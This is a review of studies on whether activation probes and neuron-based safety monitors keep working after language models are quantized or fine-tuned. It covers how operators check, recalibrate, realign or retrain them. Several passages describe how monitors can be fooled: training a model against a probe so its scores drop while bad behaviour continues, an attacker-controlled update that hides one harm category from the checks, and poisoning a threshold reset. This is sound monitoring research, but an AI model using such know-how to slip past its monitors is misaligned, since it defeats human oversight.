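In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They covered four targets, which were harmful requests, high-stakes requests, private data and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. The refusal-compliance probe separates the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones that resemble them, and doesn't predict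 refusals despite its name.

Duan tested each monitor at six layers, with five probes per layer, each trained on a different sample of the data. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and sample is one cell, and 2,520 cells had results.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
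| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Across all quantization cells, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9%. Duan suggests that quantization does less damage because, unlike fine-tuning, it is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which also tends to keep its activations the same.

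The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is too large to be chance, but the exact percentages for fine-tuning are less certain because the 720 cells come from only six adapters. Duan trained each model on three datasets: general instructions, safety and removing private data. Duan also trained three safety adapters that differed only in random seed, and the median change in AUROC varied between them by up to 0.024, about two thirds of the typical loss of 0.037.

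LoRA and merged LoRA gave almost identical results, and 98% of the cells with large drops were the same in both. So the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the operator runs the adapter. QLoRA is harder to compare because Duan trained the QLoRA adapters only on safety data, while the LoRA average also includes the other two datasets. A difference between the averages could therefore come from the 4-bit weights, the training data, or both.

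The damage also depended on what the monitor was looking for:

| Monitor | AUROC before | Median change | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of the cells behind these figures involve quantization, which caused only 16 large drops in the whole study, so the rates for fine-tuning alone are higher. Even if all 16 were in the private-data monitor, 82% of that monitor's fine-tuning cells would still show a large drop.

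AUROC also understates the loss for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, the detection rate for harmful requests fell by a median of 10 percentage points, while AUROC fell by only 0.024. The 10-point figure is rough because the test set had at most 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two prompts.

Changing the model may hurt probes that read its answer more than probes that read the prompt. In a check on 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for answer probes and 0.030 for prompt probes. This matters for systems like Anthropic's, which score the answer as the model writes it.

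### The signal usually moves rather than vanishing

A frozen probe could fail because the updated model no longer separates harmful from harmless requests, or because it separates them along a different direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations. In 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so the updated models nearly always still separated harmful from harmless requests.

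A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations for harmless requests centre on one point and those for harmful requests on another, 4 units away along the probe's direction. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For two bell curves whose centres are d apart along the probe's direction,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With d = 4, this gives 0.998. Now suppose an update turns the line between the two centres by 60°. They are still 4 units apart, but only 4 × cos 60° = 2 of those units lie along the probe's old direction, so its AUROC falls to 0.92. A new probe would find the new direction and score 0.998 again.

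The same arithmetic may partly explain why some monitors are more fragile. A given turn lowers AUROC more for monitors that separated their classes less cleanly to begin with. A 30° turn would lower it by about 0.01 for the refusal-compliance monitor, 0.016 for the high-stakes monitor, 0.028 for the harmful-request monitor and 0.035 for the private-data monitor. Duan found the same order and losses of roughly the same size, except that the private-data monitor lost far more than predicted.

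Duan offers two explanations for that. First, private data is a narrow, surface-level property of a text, which the model may represent in directions that training easily disturbs. Second, some of the adapters were trained specifically to remove private data. The first explanation seems more important, because in a smaller set of tests the private-data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including ones aimed at safety. Safety training left the refusal-compliance monitor almost unharmed, so training a model on a subject doesn't necessarily damage a monitor for it.

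### How a threshold fails while AUROC holds

An update can also shift all the scores up or down together. If the threshold is frozen, the classifier then flags more or fewer requests than before. AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on how often harmful requests score above harmless ones.

Suppose scores for harmless requests have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for harmful requests have a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless requests and 95% of the harmful ones. The table shows how these rates change if a model update raises or lowers every score by 1.

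| | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 95% | 0.998 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 9.2% | 99.6% | 0.998 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 75% | 0.998 |

If one request in a thousand is harmful, the upward shift raises false alarms from about 1,000 to about 9,200 per 100,000 requests, which reviewers would notice quickly. The downward shift is more dangerous because its only visible sign is fewer alarms, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement.

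A wider spread of scores can similarly raise the false positive rate. If the mean of the harmless scores stays at 0 but their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.3, the same threshold flags 3.7% of them.

### Frozen thresholds on released models

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured these shifts in 16 updates between public models. They tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, for 18 cases in total. In each case, they trained a linear probe on the older model's activations, averaged over each prompt's tokens, at the layer where the probe worked best. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model.

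The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. None of the 18 monitors met Duan's criteria for a problem, which were a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or a final AUROC below 0.70.

The table gives six of the cases. An "instruct" model is one the developer has trained to follow instructions, while a base model only continues text.

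| Update | Test prompts | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
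| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | WildGuardMix | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

The largest rise was in Mistral-7B, where the average false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiplier of 17.4 is higher than the ratio of these two numbers because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts.) The detection rate also doubled, but if one request in a thousand were harmful, the monitor would catch only about 40 more attacks per 100,000 requests while raising about 14,000 more false alarms.

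Performance on hard negatives fell even more. At one middle layer, the frozen Mistral probe flagged 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts before the update and 48.0% afterwards.

When Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from v0.1 to v0.2, the monitor became too lenient. It flagged about a twentieth as many harmless prompts as before, but only half as many harmful ones. The update also changed how the model encodes token positions and removed a limit on how far back its attention reaches, so further training may not be the only cause. A single case can't show how common such failures are.

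The classifiers degraded most when an update started from a base model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the study's first phase, which all started from base models, but in only two of the nine in its second phase, most of which started from instruct models. Shire and Kim warn against concluding from this that routine updates to a finished chat model are fairly safe, because the prompts also differed between phases. They used plain prompts in the first phase and each instruct model's own chat format in the second, so either the starting model or the prompt format could explain the result.

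The effect of an update also depends on how the probe reads the prompt. When the probe averaged over the user's words, two updates raised the false-positive rate or left it roughly unchanged. When Shire and Kim used the last position of the formatted prompt instead, the same updates cut the rate by more than half. Shire and Kim also chose new layers and probe settings for this test, so the change of position may not fully explain the difference.

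A looser threshold was somewhat less sensitive to changes in the model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in five cases with a 5% target, compared with ten cases with a 1% target. Most of the difference comes from cases where the rate had only just doubled at the 1% target, so this result isn't a reason to trust a frozen threshold.

Shire and Kim's results look milder than Duan's on AUROC alone, probably in part because of the choice of layer. Duan averaged over six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's main results use the best one. At other layers, they saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA themselves and found a median loss of only about 0.009 at the best layer, against Duan's 0.037. The two studies used different models, prompts and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim don't explain the gap.

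Neither study shows whether a threshold chosen before quantization still works afterward. Duan reports no false-positive rates at a frozen threshold, and Shire and Kim didn't quantize their models. The small AUROC losses are reassuring, but as the example with shifted scores shows, they aren't enough to establish that the threshold still works.

### What moves the scores

Most of the damage in Shire and Kim's cases came from changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores. They adjusted the scores from before each update to the new mean and standard deviation, then calculated how many would cross the old threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 tests, which covered several layers of each second-phase model. Adjusting only the mean was enough in 46. In the 22 tests where the false-positive rate had clearly moved, adjusting both was enough in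 17 and adjusting only the mean in 9, so a uniform shift in the scores explains only part of the damage.

Training a model for safety seems to move the scores more than general training does. After 25 steps of LoRA training on general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target, compared with 21 times after 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safer and less safe answers. Longer training did less damage than 25 steps did, so an operator can't assume that a brief fine-tune is harmless. These results come from one training run per dataset on one model.

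The direction of the change helps to explain the difference. Shire and Kim measured how far the average activation for harmless prompts moved at layer 12, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Safety training moved it 51.2 units, almost at right angles to the probe's direction (cosine 0.041), but this still shifted it 2.1 units towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. General training moved it 28.9 units, of which less than 0.04 were along the probe's direction (cosine −0.0013). Shire and Kim interpret this as evidence that safety training makes the probe score harmless prompts as more harmful, though they haven't shown that this causes the difference.

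*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a similar shift, though it did not study monitors. Training a model on a narrow subject added a bias to its activations that was strong enough for an AI agent to work out what the training was about. If the bias is roughly the same vector c on every text, it adds about v·c to every score of a probe with weights v, which would produce the kind of common shift seen in the example.

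A frozen monitor is more likely to fail if the developer trains the model on the monitor's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training models to lower the scores of probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. If the probe is frozen, its score can fall while the bad behaviour continues. Neuron-based classifiers could fail the same way, perhaps more easily, since training can lower a neuron's activation just by changing its gate weights. The next section covers checks and repairs, including realigning activations and resetting thresholds.

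### Artificial noise gives a bleaker picture

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues report a much larger failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (ICLR 2026). They simulated model updates by adding noise to the vectors that a safety classifier reads. Noise of size 0.02, which they equate with turning the vector by about 1°, cut AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, the same as guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of its errors were made with high confidence, so an operator who watched only its confidence might not notice the failure.

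Released updates have not had this effect on the probes tested by Duan or by Shire and Kim. After fine-tuning, most of Duan's cells lost less than 0.05 of AUROC, and Shire and Kim's lost almost none. Such updates change activations systematically, often moving many texts in the same direction, which preserves most of the ranking. Independent noise destroys the ranking because it moves each text differently.

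The result is also hard to reconcile with the effects of typing mistakes. In David and colleagues' experiments, changing the final punctuation mark turned the last token's vector by 26°, yet small mistakes near the end of a message barely lowered their probe's AUROC. A 1° change could reduce a linear classifier to guessing only if harmful and harmless texts lay extremely close together along the classifier's direction. That may be true of the classifier Sahoo and colleagues tested, but it doesn't seem to be true of safety probes in general.

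They also found that harmful and harmless texts were 20% less separable in instruction-tuned models than in base models. In all eight of Shire and Kim's comparisons between a base model and its instruct version, however, refitting the probe after the update slightly improved its AUROC, by a median of 0.006. The two papers measure separability differently, so their results may not conflict directly, but together they offer little support for the idea that instruction training makes harm harder to detect.

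The paper's warning that a probe can be both wrong and confident also applies to real updates, because an update that adds a constant to every score pushes many harmless requests further into the harmful range.

### What is known about neurons

Neurons might survive updates better than probes do. In the example where an update turned the direction of harm by 60°, the probe failed because its weights stayed fixed. Training could turn a neuron's gate weights g along with that direction and leave g·x almost unchanged. The model's later layers depend on its neurons but not on the probe, so training that preserves the model's abilities will tend to keep the neurons working.

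Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They studied models fine-tuned to have deliberate flaws, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. They compared each neuron in these models with the same neuron in the base version. This let them find the neurons behind the new behaviour, and an auditor could use the method to uncover what the training had done. The comparison would make little sense if fine-tuning changed the function of most neurons.

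*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) also found only small changes in neurons' activation patterns after fine-tuning in three families of models, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5. The weights of the original and fine-tuned models were also very similar. But these measurements are averages over whole layers. A monitor may depend on ten neurons out of several hundred thousand, and those ten could change a lot without noticeably affecting the average.

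The closest thing to a test of a frozen neuron monitor involves false answers rather than harm. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained sparse logistic regression classifiers on six instruct models to predict when an answer would be wrong, then applied them unchanged to the corresponding base models. Each classifier used a tiny share of the model's neurons, about nine in Llama-3.1-8B. On three sets of questions, the classifiers still ranked wrong answers above right ones much more often than chance, with AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on one set.

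Gao and colleagues didn't keep the old threshold. They considered it unreliable because the size of activations often shifts a lot between a base model and its instruct version, so they reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Shire and Kim found the same pattern for probes, where the ranking of inputs holds up after the model changes but the old threshold may not. Gao and colleagues also tested transfer from the newer model to the older one, whereas an operator needs a monitor that still works after an update to the newer model.

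A neuron's threshold can fail after an update even if the neuron still responds to the same content. Suppose a neuron has g·x = 3 and u·x = 2 on a harmless question about malware, which gives an activation of 5.7, just below a threshold of 6. If an update raises both inputs by 10%, to 3.3 and 2.2, the activation rises by 22%, to 7.0, because a gated neuron multiplies its two inputs. The monitor then raises a false alarm, although the neuron still responds to malware and anyone reading the passages that activate it most strongly would describe it as before.

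There is some direct evidence that activations move this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) found that LoRA training consistently raised the activations of some neurons and lowered those of others. It singled out the neurons that changed most, so it doesn't show what happens to a typical neuron. Chen and colleagues' safety training also changed neurons' activations, although it didn't change the neurons' own weights.

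Fine-tuning can also change how such neurons affect a model's behaviour. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) picked the 0.1% of neurons that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, separately for base models and their instruct versions. Silencing these neurons cut refusals by more than half in six of eight instruct models. In the base models, changing their activations altered the content of the answers but didn't produce refusals. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing ability to distinguish harmful prompts into a mechanism for refusal. This is mildly encouraging for a monitor, because the signal existed before fine-tuning. But since they chose the neurons afresh for each model, the experiment doesn't show that neurons chosen before an update would still work afterwards.

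Fine-tuning may also make a monitor less reliable by reusing old neurons for a new purpose. For example, training a model to write security reports for a bank may make its existing malware neurons activate more often on ordinary banking text. Those neurons would still add the same thing to the residual stream when active, but a monitor that relied on them would raise more false alarms.

Quantization is probably less of a worry. Both g·x and u·x are linear readings of the vector x, like a probe's score, and Duan found that such readings mostly keep their ranking after quantization. Rounding g and u also adds error, about 0.2 in the 4-bit example above. For the malware neuron with an activation of 5.7, an error of that size in g·x alone would move the activation by about 0.4, enough to cross a threshold of 6. The false-positive rate may therefore change if the threshold is close to many harmless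 scores.

### Neuron numbers in a separately trained model

A monitor identifies a neuron by its layer and number, for example neuron 5,000 in layer 20. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so neuron 5,000 in the tuned model is a modified version of the same neuron. If a developer trains a new model from scratch, the neuron with that number could have an unrelated function.

This is because the order of the neurons in a layer has no effect on what the model computes. The feed-forward part adds up the neurons' contributions:

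output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_n w_n

Swapping neurons 5,000 and 7,000 in a layer, along with all their weights, only changes the order in which their contributions are added, so the model's output stays the same. Training starts from random weights, and which neuron ends up with which function depends on chance. Two training runs could therefore produce a malware neuron at different numbers, or in different layers. One of the models might also spread the same function over several neurons, so that no single neuron matches the other model's malware neuron.

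You can't always tell from a release's name whether the developer trained a new model from scratch. Shire and Kim found that a probe trained on the Llama 3 base model had the same AUROC on the Llama 3.1 base model to three decimal places, which suggests that the two models share a common origin. If they had been trained separately, their residual streams would almost certainly be arranged differently, and the old probe would be close to useless. Shire and Kim couldn't test a Gemma 2 probe on Gemma 3 because the two models' vectors have different lengths.

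A builder with access to both models' weights can compare a neuron's gate weights in the old model with those in the new one. If their cosine similarity is close to 1, the neuron is probably still in the same position. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 weights would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01, positive or negative. If the similarity is that low, the builder has to search the new model for suitable neurons, using labelled examples or new descriptions, and set a new threshold for each one.

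## How is a monitor checked and repaired after an update?

An operator who has kept the harmless prompts used to set a monitor's threshold can run them through the new model soon after an update. The resulting scores show whether the false-positive rate has changed, and they are enough to set a new threshold. Checking whether the monitor still catches attacks is harder because it requires labelled harmful prompts. Nearly all the evidence comes from probes that use whole activation vectors, but some of the methods need only a monitor's scores, so they also work for monitors built from neurons.

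### Checking the false-positive rate

The simplest check is to count how many stored harmless prompts score above the threshold before and after the update. If 10 of 1,000 did before and 60 do now, the false-positive rate has risen about sixfold.

Shire and Kim also tested a check that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. It treats the scores as a bell curve and estimates

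change in false-positive rate = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Here T is the frozen threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, μ₁ and σ₁ are their values after it, and Q(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z. If T is 2.33, the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1, the estimated rate rises from 1% to 4.8%. The check raises an alarm if the rate has at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

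Several checks were compared on 156 cases, each covering one update, one prompt collection and one layer. About 103 cases were damaged, meaning that the real false-positive rate, measured on separate harmless prompts, had risen or fallen by at least a factor of two.

| Check | Prompts needed | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall in AUROC, or AUROC below 0.70 | Harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 100% |
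| Estimated false-positive rate | Harmless | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting prompts above the threshold | Harmless | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Any change in the distribution of scores | Harmless | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC check needs the most data, and it misses almost everything because these updates mostly moved the scores without changing their order. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in the last row also responds to changes far below the threshold, which don't affect the false-positive rate.

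Counting and estimating both produce some errors, partly because few prompts score near the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the result depends on only about ten of them. An operator with a 0.1% target would need about 10,000 prompts for the same precision.

Comparing the two models' activations directly is a poor way to check whether the monitor still works. A standard measure of similarity between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the monitor's false-positive rate more than tripled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) likewise found that the angle between two models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked.

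### Why operators still need harmful prompts

Testing a monitor only on harmless prompts can't show how many attacks it catches. For example, an update might lower the monitor's scores only for self-harm requests, and these tests would not detect the drop.

Shire and Kim produced failures of this kind deliberately by acting as an attacker who controls the update. They trained the model to lower the probe's scores for one harm category while behaving normally otherwise. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs, reducing detection of that category by at least 10 percentage points without triggering the AUROC check or the estimated-rate check.

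One defence is to hold back labelled harmful prompts, between 47 and 99 per category, and measure how many the monitor still catches after the update. In testing, this revealed all the successful attacks. However, the defence was designed after the attacks had been seen, and no attacker tried to get around it. It also covers only the categories for which the operator has prompts, and only while those prompts stay secret.

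An update could also accidentally weaken detection of one category without changing the overall rates much. An operator should therefore measure detection separately for each category, using the same prompts before and after the update.

### Which monitors to check first

Duan trained a predictor to estimate which monitors will lose the most AUROC after an update. It makes this estimate before anyone tests the monitors on the updated model, using inputs such as the kind of update, the monitor's subject, layer and pre-update AUROC, and how far apart harmful and harmless activations are.

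Duan compared the predictor's rankings with those from simple tables of average past losses. On kinds of update missing from its training data, the predicted and real losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.58 for the best table. On a model missing from the training data, the advantage was smaller (0.67 against 0.64), which isn't surprising because the study had only two models. An operator who could recheck only 30% of cases would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops with the predictor than with the alternatives.

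The predictor can help operators decide which monitors to check first, but it forecasts losses in AUROC, so it won't catch a threshold that fails while AUROC stays steady. Checking a probe on 1,000 stored prompts takes so little compute that most operators could check every monitor. The predictor is more useful for a company that hosts hundreds of fine-tuned models, each with several monitors.

### Resetting the threshold

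If harmful requests still score above harmless ones, the operator can keep the probe and move its threshold:

1. Run m stored harmless prompts through the updated model and score them with the old probe.
2. Choose the share α of harmless requests that the monitor may flag.
3. Set the new threshold to the smallest score t for which

(number of harmless scores at or above t) / m ≤ α

With m = 1,000 and α = 1%, the new threshold is the tenth-highest harmless score, assuming no ties.

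In all nine main cases of Shire and Kim's first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It also worked for a probe with a small neural network in place of the linear classifier, though they report less precise figures for that probe.

Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the update raised detection from 39.6% to 79.1% but also increased false alarms. The reset removed the extra false alarms, but detection fell to 35.1%, slightly below its level before the update.

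The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic whose false-positive rate the operator wants to control. *The Base Case*, an anonymous paper under review since October 2026, found that a reset using harmless inputs from another population left the rate off target, as Shire and Kim report.

A few harmful prompts among the stored ones can ruin a reset. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the monitor caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts afterwards. The ten prompts took up the whole 1% allowance and pushed the threshold above every harmless score. Shire and Kim tested this as an attack, but ordinary labelling errors could have the same effect. This is another reason to read the highest-scoring prompts.

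The threshold can instead be set on live traffic, so that the monitor flags the same share of requests as before, but this works only if the share of harmful requests stays the same. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful, and the monitor catches 40% of it and flags 1% of the rest, or about 1.4% of all traffic. If harmful requests rise to 5% of traffic, a threshold that still flags 1.4% of traffic can catch at most 28% of them. In a test with this rise, the detection rate fell to between 20% and 23% on one collection of prompts and about 32% on another.

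### Mapping new activations back to old ones

Moving the threshold can't help much if an update has mixed up the order of the scores, as fine-tuning often did in Duan's study. Realignment tries to restore the order without labels. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, finds a matrix A that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible, and gives the old probe A·r_new instead of r_new. In their usual forms, the two methods that Shire and Kim tested are:

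- Ridge: choose A to minimize Σ‖r_old − A·r_new‖² + λ‖A‖².
- Procrustes: choose A to minimize Σ‖r_old − A·r_new‖², allowing only rotations and reflections.

The sums run over the prompts, and λ penalizes large entries in A. If an update had only rotated every activation by 60°, Procrustes would find the opposite rotation and recover the old scores exactly.

For a linear probe with weights v, the realigned score is v·(A·r_new) = (Aᵀv)·r_new, so realignment is equivalent to giving the probe new weights. With the ridge method, these are the weights a new linear regression would learn if trained to reproduce the old probe's scores on the unlabelled prompts. Realignment can therefore recover what the old probe learned, including its mistakes.

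Duan tried realignment on 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that needed it. The private-data monitors originally had an AUROC of 0.855 and had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of prompts made the monitors worse, so the repair depended on matching the models' activations.

Shire and Kim found that realignment often left the false-positive rate well off target. They tested 27 cases, made up of the nine main cases from each phase and nine LoRA runs. The two studies measured success differently:

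| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Recovers at least half of the lost AUROC, or brings it above 0.70 | False-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 of its target, at the old threshold |
| Result | 111 of 111 | Ridge: 0 of 27; Procrustes: 14 of 27 |

These results are compatible. The update hadn't damaged AUROC enough to need repair by Duan's standard in any of the 27 cases, and AUROC remained acceptable after realignment. Duan's success criterion didn't include the false-positive rate at the old threshold.

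Duan also concludes that no monitor needed score calibration, which adjusts the probe's scores after it computes them. But calibration usually applies an increasing function, which leaves the order of the scores and therefore AUROC unchanged. A test based on AUROC couldn't have shown that calibration was needed.

Ridge may miss the target because it tends to pull its predictions towards the average. If this shrank the standard deviation of harmless scores from 1 to 0.8, a threshold of 2.33 would flag 0.2% of harmless requests instead of 1%. Shire and Kim got mixed results when they tested this explanation.

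Realignment doesn't always restore AUROC. In *Fighting the Drift* (2026), an anonymous paper, it closed much of the gap between the old probe and a retrained one, but sometimes did worse than leaving the old probe alone. An operator who realigns a monitor should compare it with the old one on labelled prompts, then reset the threshold using the realigned monitor's scores on harmless prompts.

### Retraining the probe

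Retraining the monitor may not require any new labels if the existing ones describe the prompts, such as whether a prompt asks for malware, because updating the model doesn't change those labels. The operator can run the old labelled prompts through the new model, fit new weights and set a threshold on separate harmless prompts. But if the labels describe the model's own behaviour, as they do for a probe that predicts refusals, someone has to collect the new model's answers and label them.

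An operator who has kept the labelled prompts should probably retrain rather than realign. Both repairs involve running stored prompts through the new model, and fitting a linear probe takes very little compute. Realignment is more useful if the operator lacks the original training data, for example because another company supplied the probe.

Retraining can also improve a monitor. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a 2026 study, compared new probes on base models with new probes on further-trained versions of those models. For OLMo-3, the probes on the further-trained models made fewer errors at every number of labels. The same was true of seven sizes of Qwen2.5, although those probes classified truth rather than harm. With 100,000 labels, the error of the probes on the further-trained Qwen2.5 models was 0.60 to 0.87 times that of the probes on the base models.

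### Training on the base model

*The Base Case* claims in its subtitle that safety probes trained on the base model "best withstand post-training and fine-tuning". According to Shire and Kim, the paper trained probes on successive versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and applied each probe unchanged to the other versions. The probes' ranking of requests held up, but a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate no longer produced that rate. The drift was larger when the update started from a base model than from a model that had already had further training.

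So training on the base model may make a probe's weights last longer, but not its threshold. Tsatsos's results fit this. In four model families, probes trained on the base model had similar accuracy on its instruct version and on a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But thresholds needed resetting for each new dataset, and the probes did worst on harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

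A developer who expects to release several versions of a model could fit one probe to the base model and set its threshold separately on each version. The Scaling Laws results suggest that this would be somewhat less accurate than training a new probe each time.

### Comparing activations with reference examples

A probe can also read how similar an activation is to those of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angles to k anchors:

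angle_i = arccos( r·a_i / (‖r‖ ‖a_i‖) )

where r is the input's activation vector and a_i is the vector for anchor i. With 300 anchors, the probe reads 300 angles, however large the model is. In the "global" version, r and a_i join the activations from several layers into one long vector.

They trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. The table shows how AUROC changed, in percentage points, after LoRA training on 256 examples.

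| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | −9.7 | −8.1 |
| Anchors, one layer | −6.8 | −13.0 |
| Anchors, six layers joined | −3.3 | −0.3 |

The global version clearly did best, but the anchors may not be the main reason. Anchors at a single layer made the loss worse on the larger model, and the update tests didn't include an ordinary probe that reads all six layers together.

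Recomputing the anchors with the updated model often helped the one-layer version but made the global version worse in several tests. After LoRA training on 512 examples, for instance, the smaller model's loss grew from 3.6 to 6.5 points. Recomputing should help if the update turns all the vectors together, since the angles between them then stay the same.

Anchors also allow a probe to move between separately trained models. An ordinary probe moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than guessing, although the models' vectors have the same length. When Bakker and Louizos used anchors to move probes that predict unsafe answers, AUROC averaged 0.864 on one dataset, compared with 0.949 for probes trained and tested on the same model. On three newer models it ranged from 0.575 to 0.792, but these figures are imprecise because few of those models' answers were unsafe. The update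 test results don't include false-positive rates at a frozen threshold, so an operator would still have to check the threshold.

### Watching scores in live traffic

Stored prompts can reveal changes in the model but not in what users write. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a way to detect input shift from live scores. The four classifiers in the study read text rather than activations, but the method needs only scores.

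The detector keeps the latest w scores and compares them with an earlier reference sample:

D = largest value of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 30% of reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 10% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.2. To choose an alarm level, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile.

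The detector found 86.8% of the shifts without raising an alarm on a matching harmless stream. With w = 100, it took about 40 requests on average to detect a shift. But these shifts were drastic, with harmless streams suddenly becoming mostly harmful. If only 1% of traffic changed, D would change by at most 0.01, while two samples of 100 scores from the same traffic typically differ by about 0.12. On more varied harmless traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the detector.

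After an alarm, Leong's system gives each text a set of plausible labels, meant to include the right one 90% of the time. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the system abstains because it may no longer classify that text reliably. To adapt to new traffic, the system gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble that traffic.

This adaptation failed silently for three of the four classifiers. The system estimates resemblance by training a model to tell old texts from new ones. That model separated them perfectly, so every old example received the same minimum weight, and the weights could not pick out the useful ones. On one kind of shift, compressing the classifiers' internal vectors to 32 numbers raised the share of sets with the right label by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another. The method has no guarantee, and the test was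 unusual because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful.

Leong also compared the scores of two classifiers and found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of the 49 attacks that fooled the other. An operator could make a similar comparison after a model update by using a text classifier, because its scores for users' requests don't depend on the monitored model. If the text classifier flags as many requests as before but the activation monitor flags three times as many, the update is probably the cause.

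### Repairing a neuron monitor

An operator can reset the threshold for a neuron in the same way as for a probe, because this requires only scores. If an update raises all of a malware neuron's activations by 22%, a new threshold restores the old behaviour exactly. For a rule that combines several neurons, the operator has to reset each threshold and then measure the false-positive rate of the whole rule.

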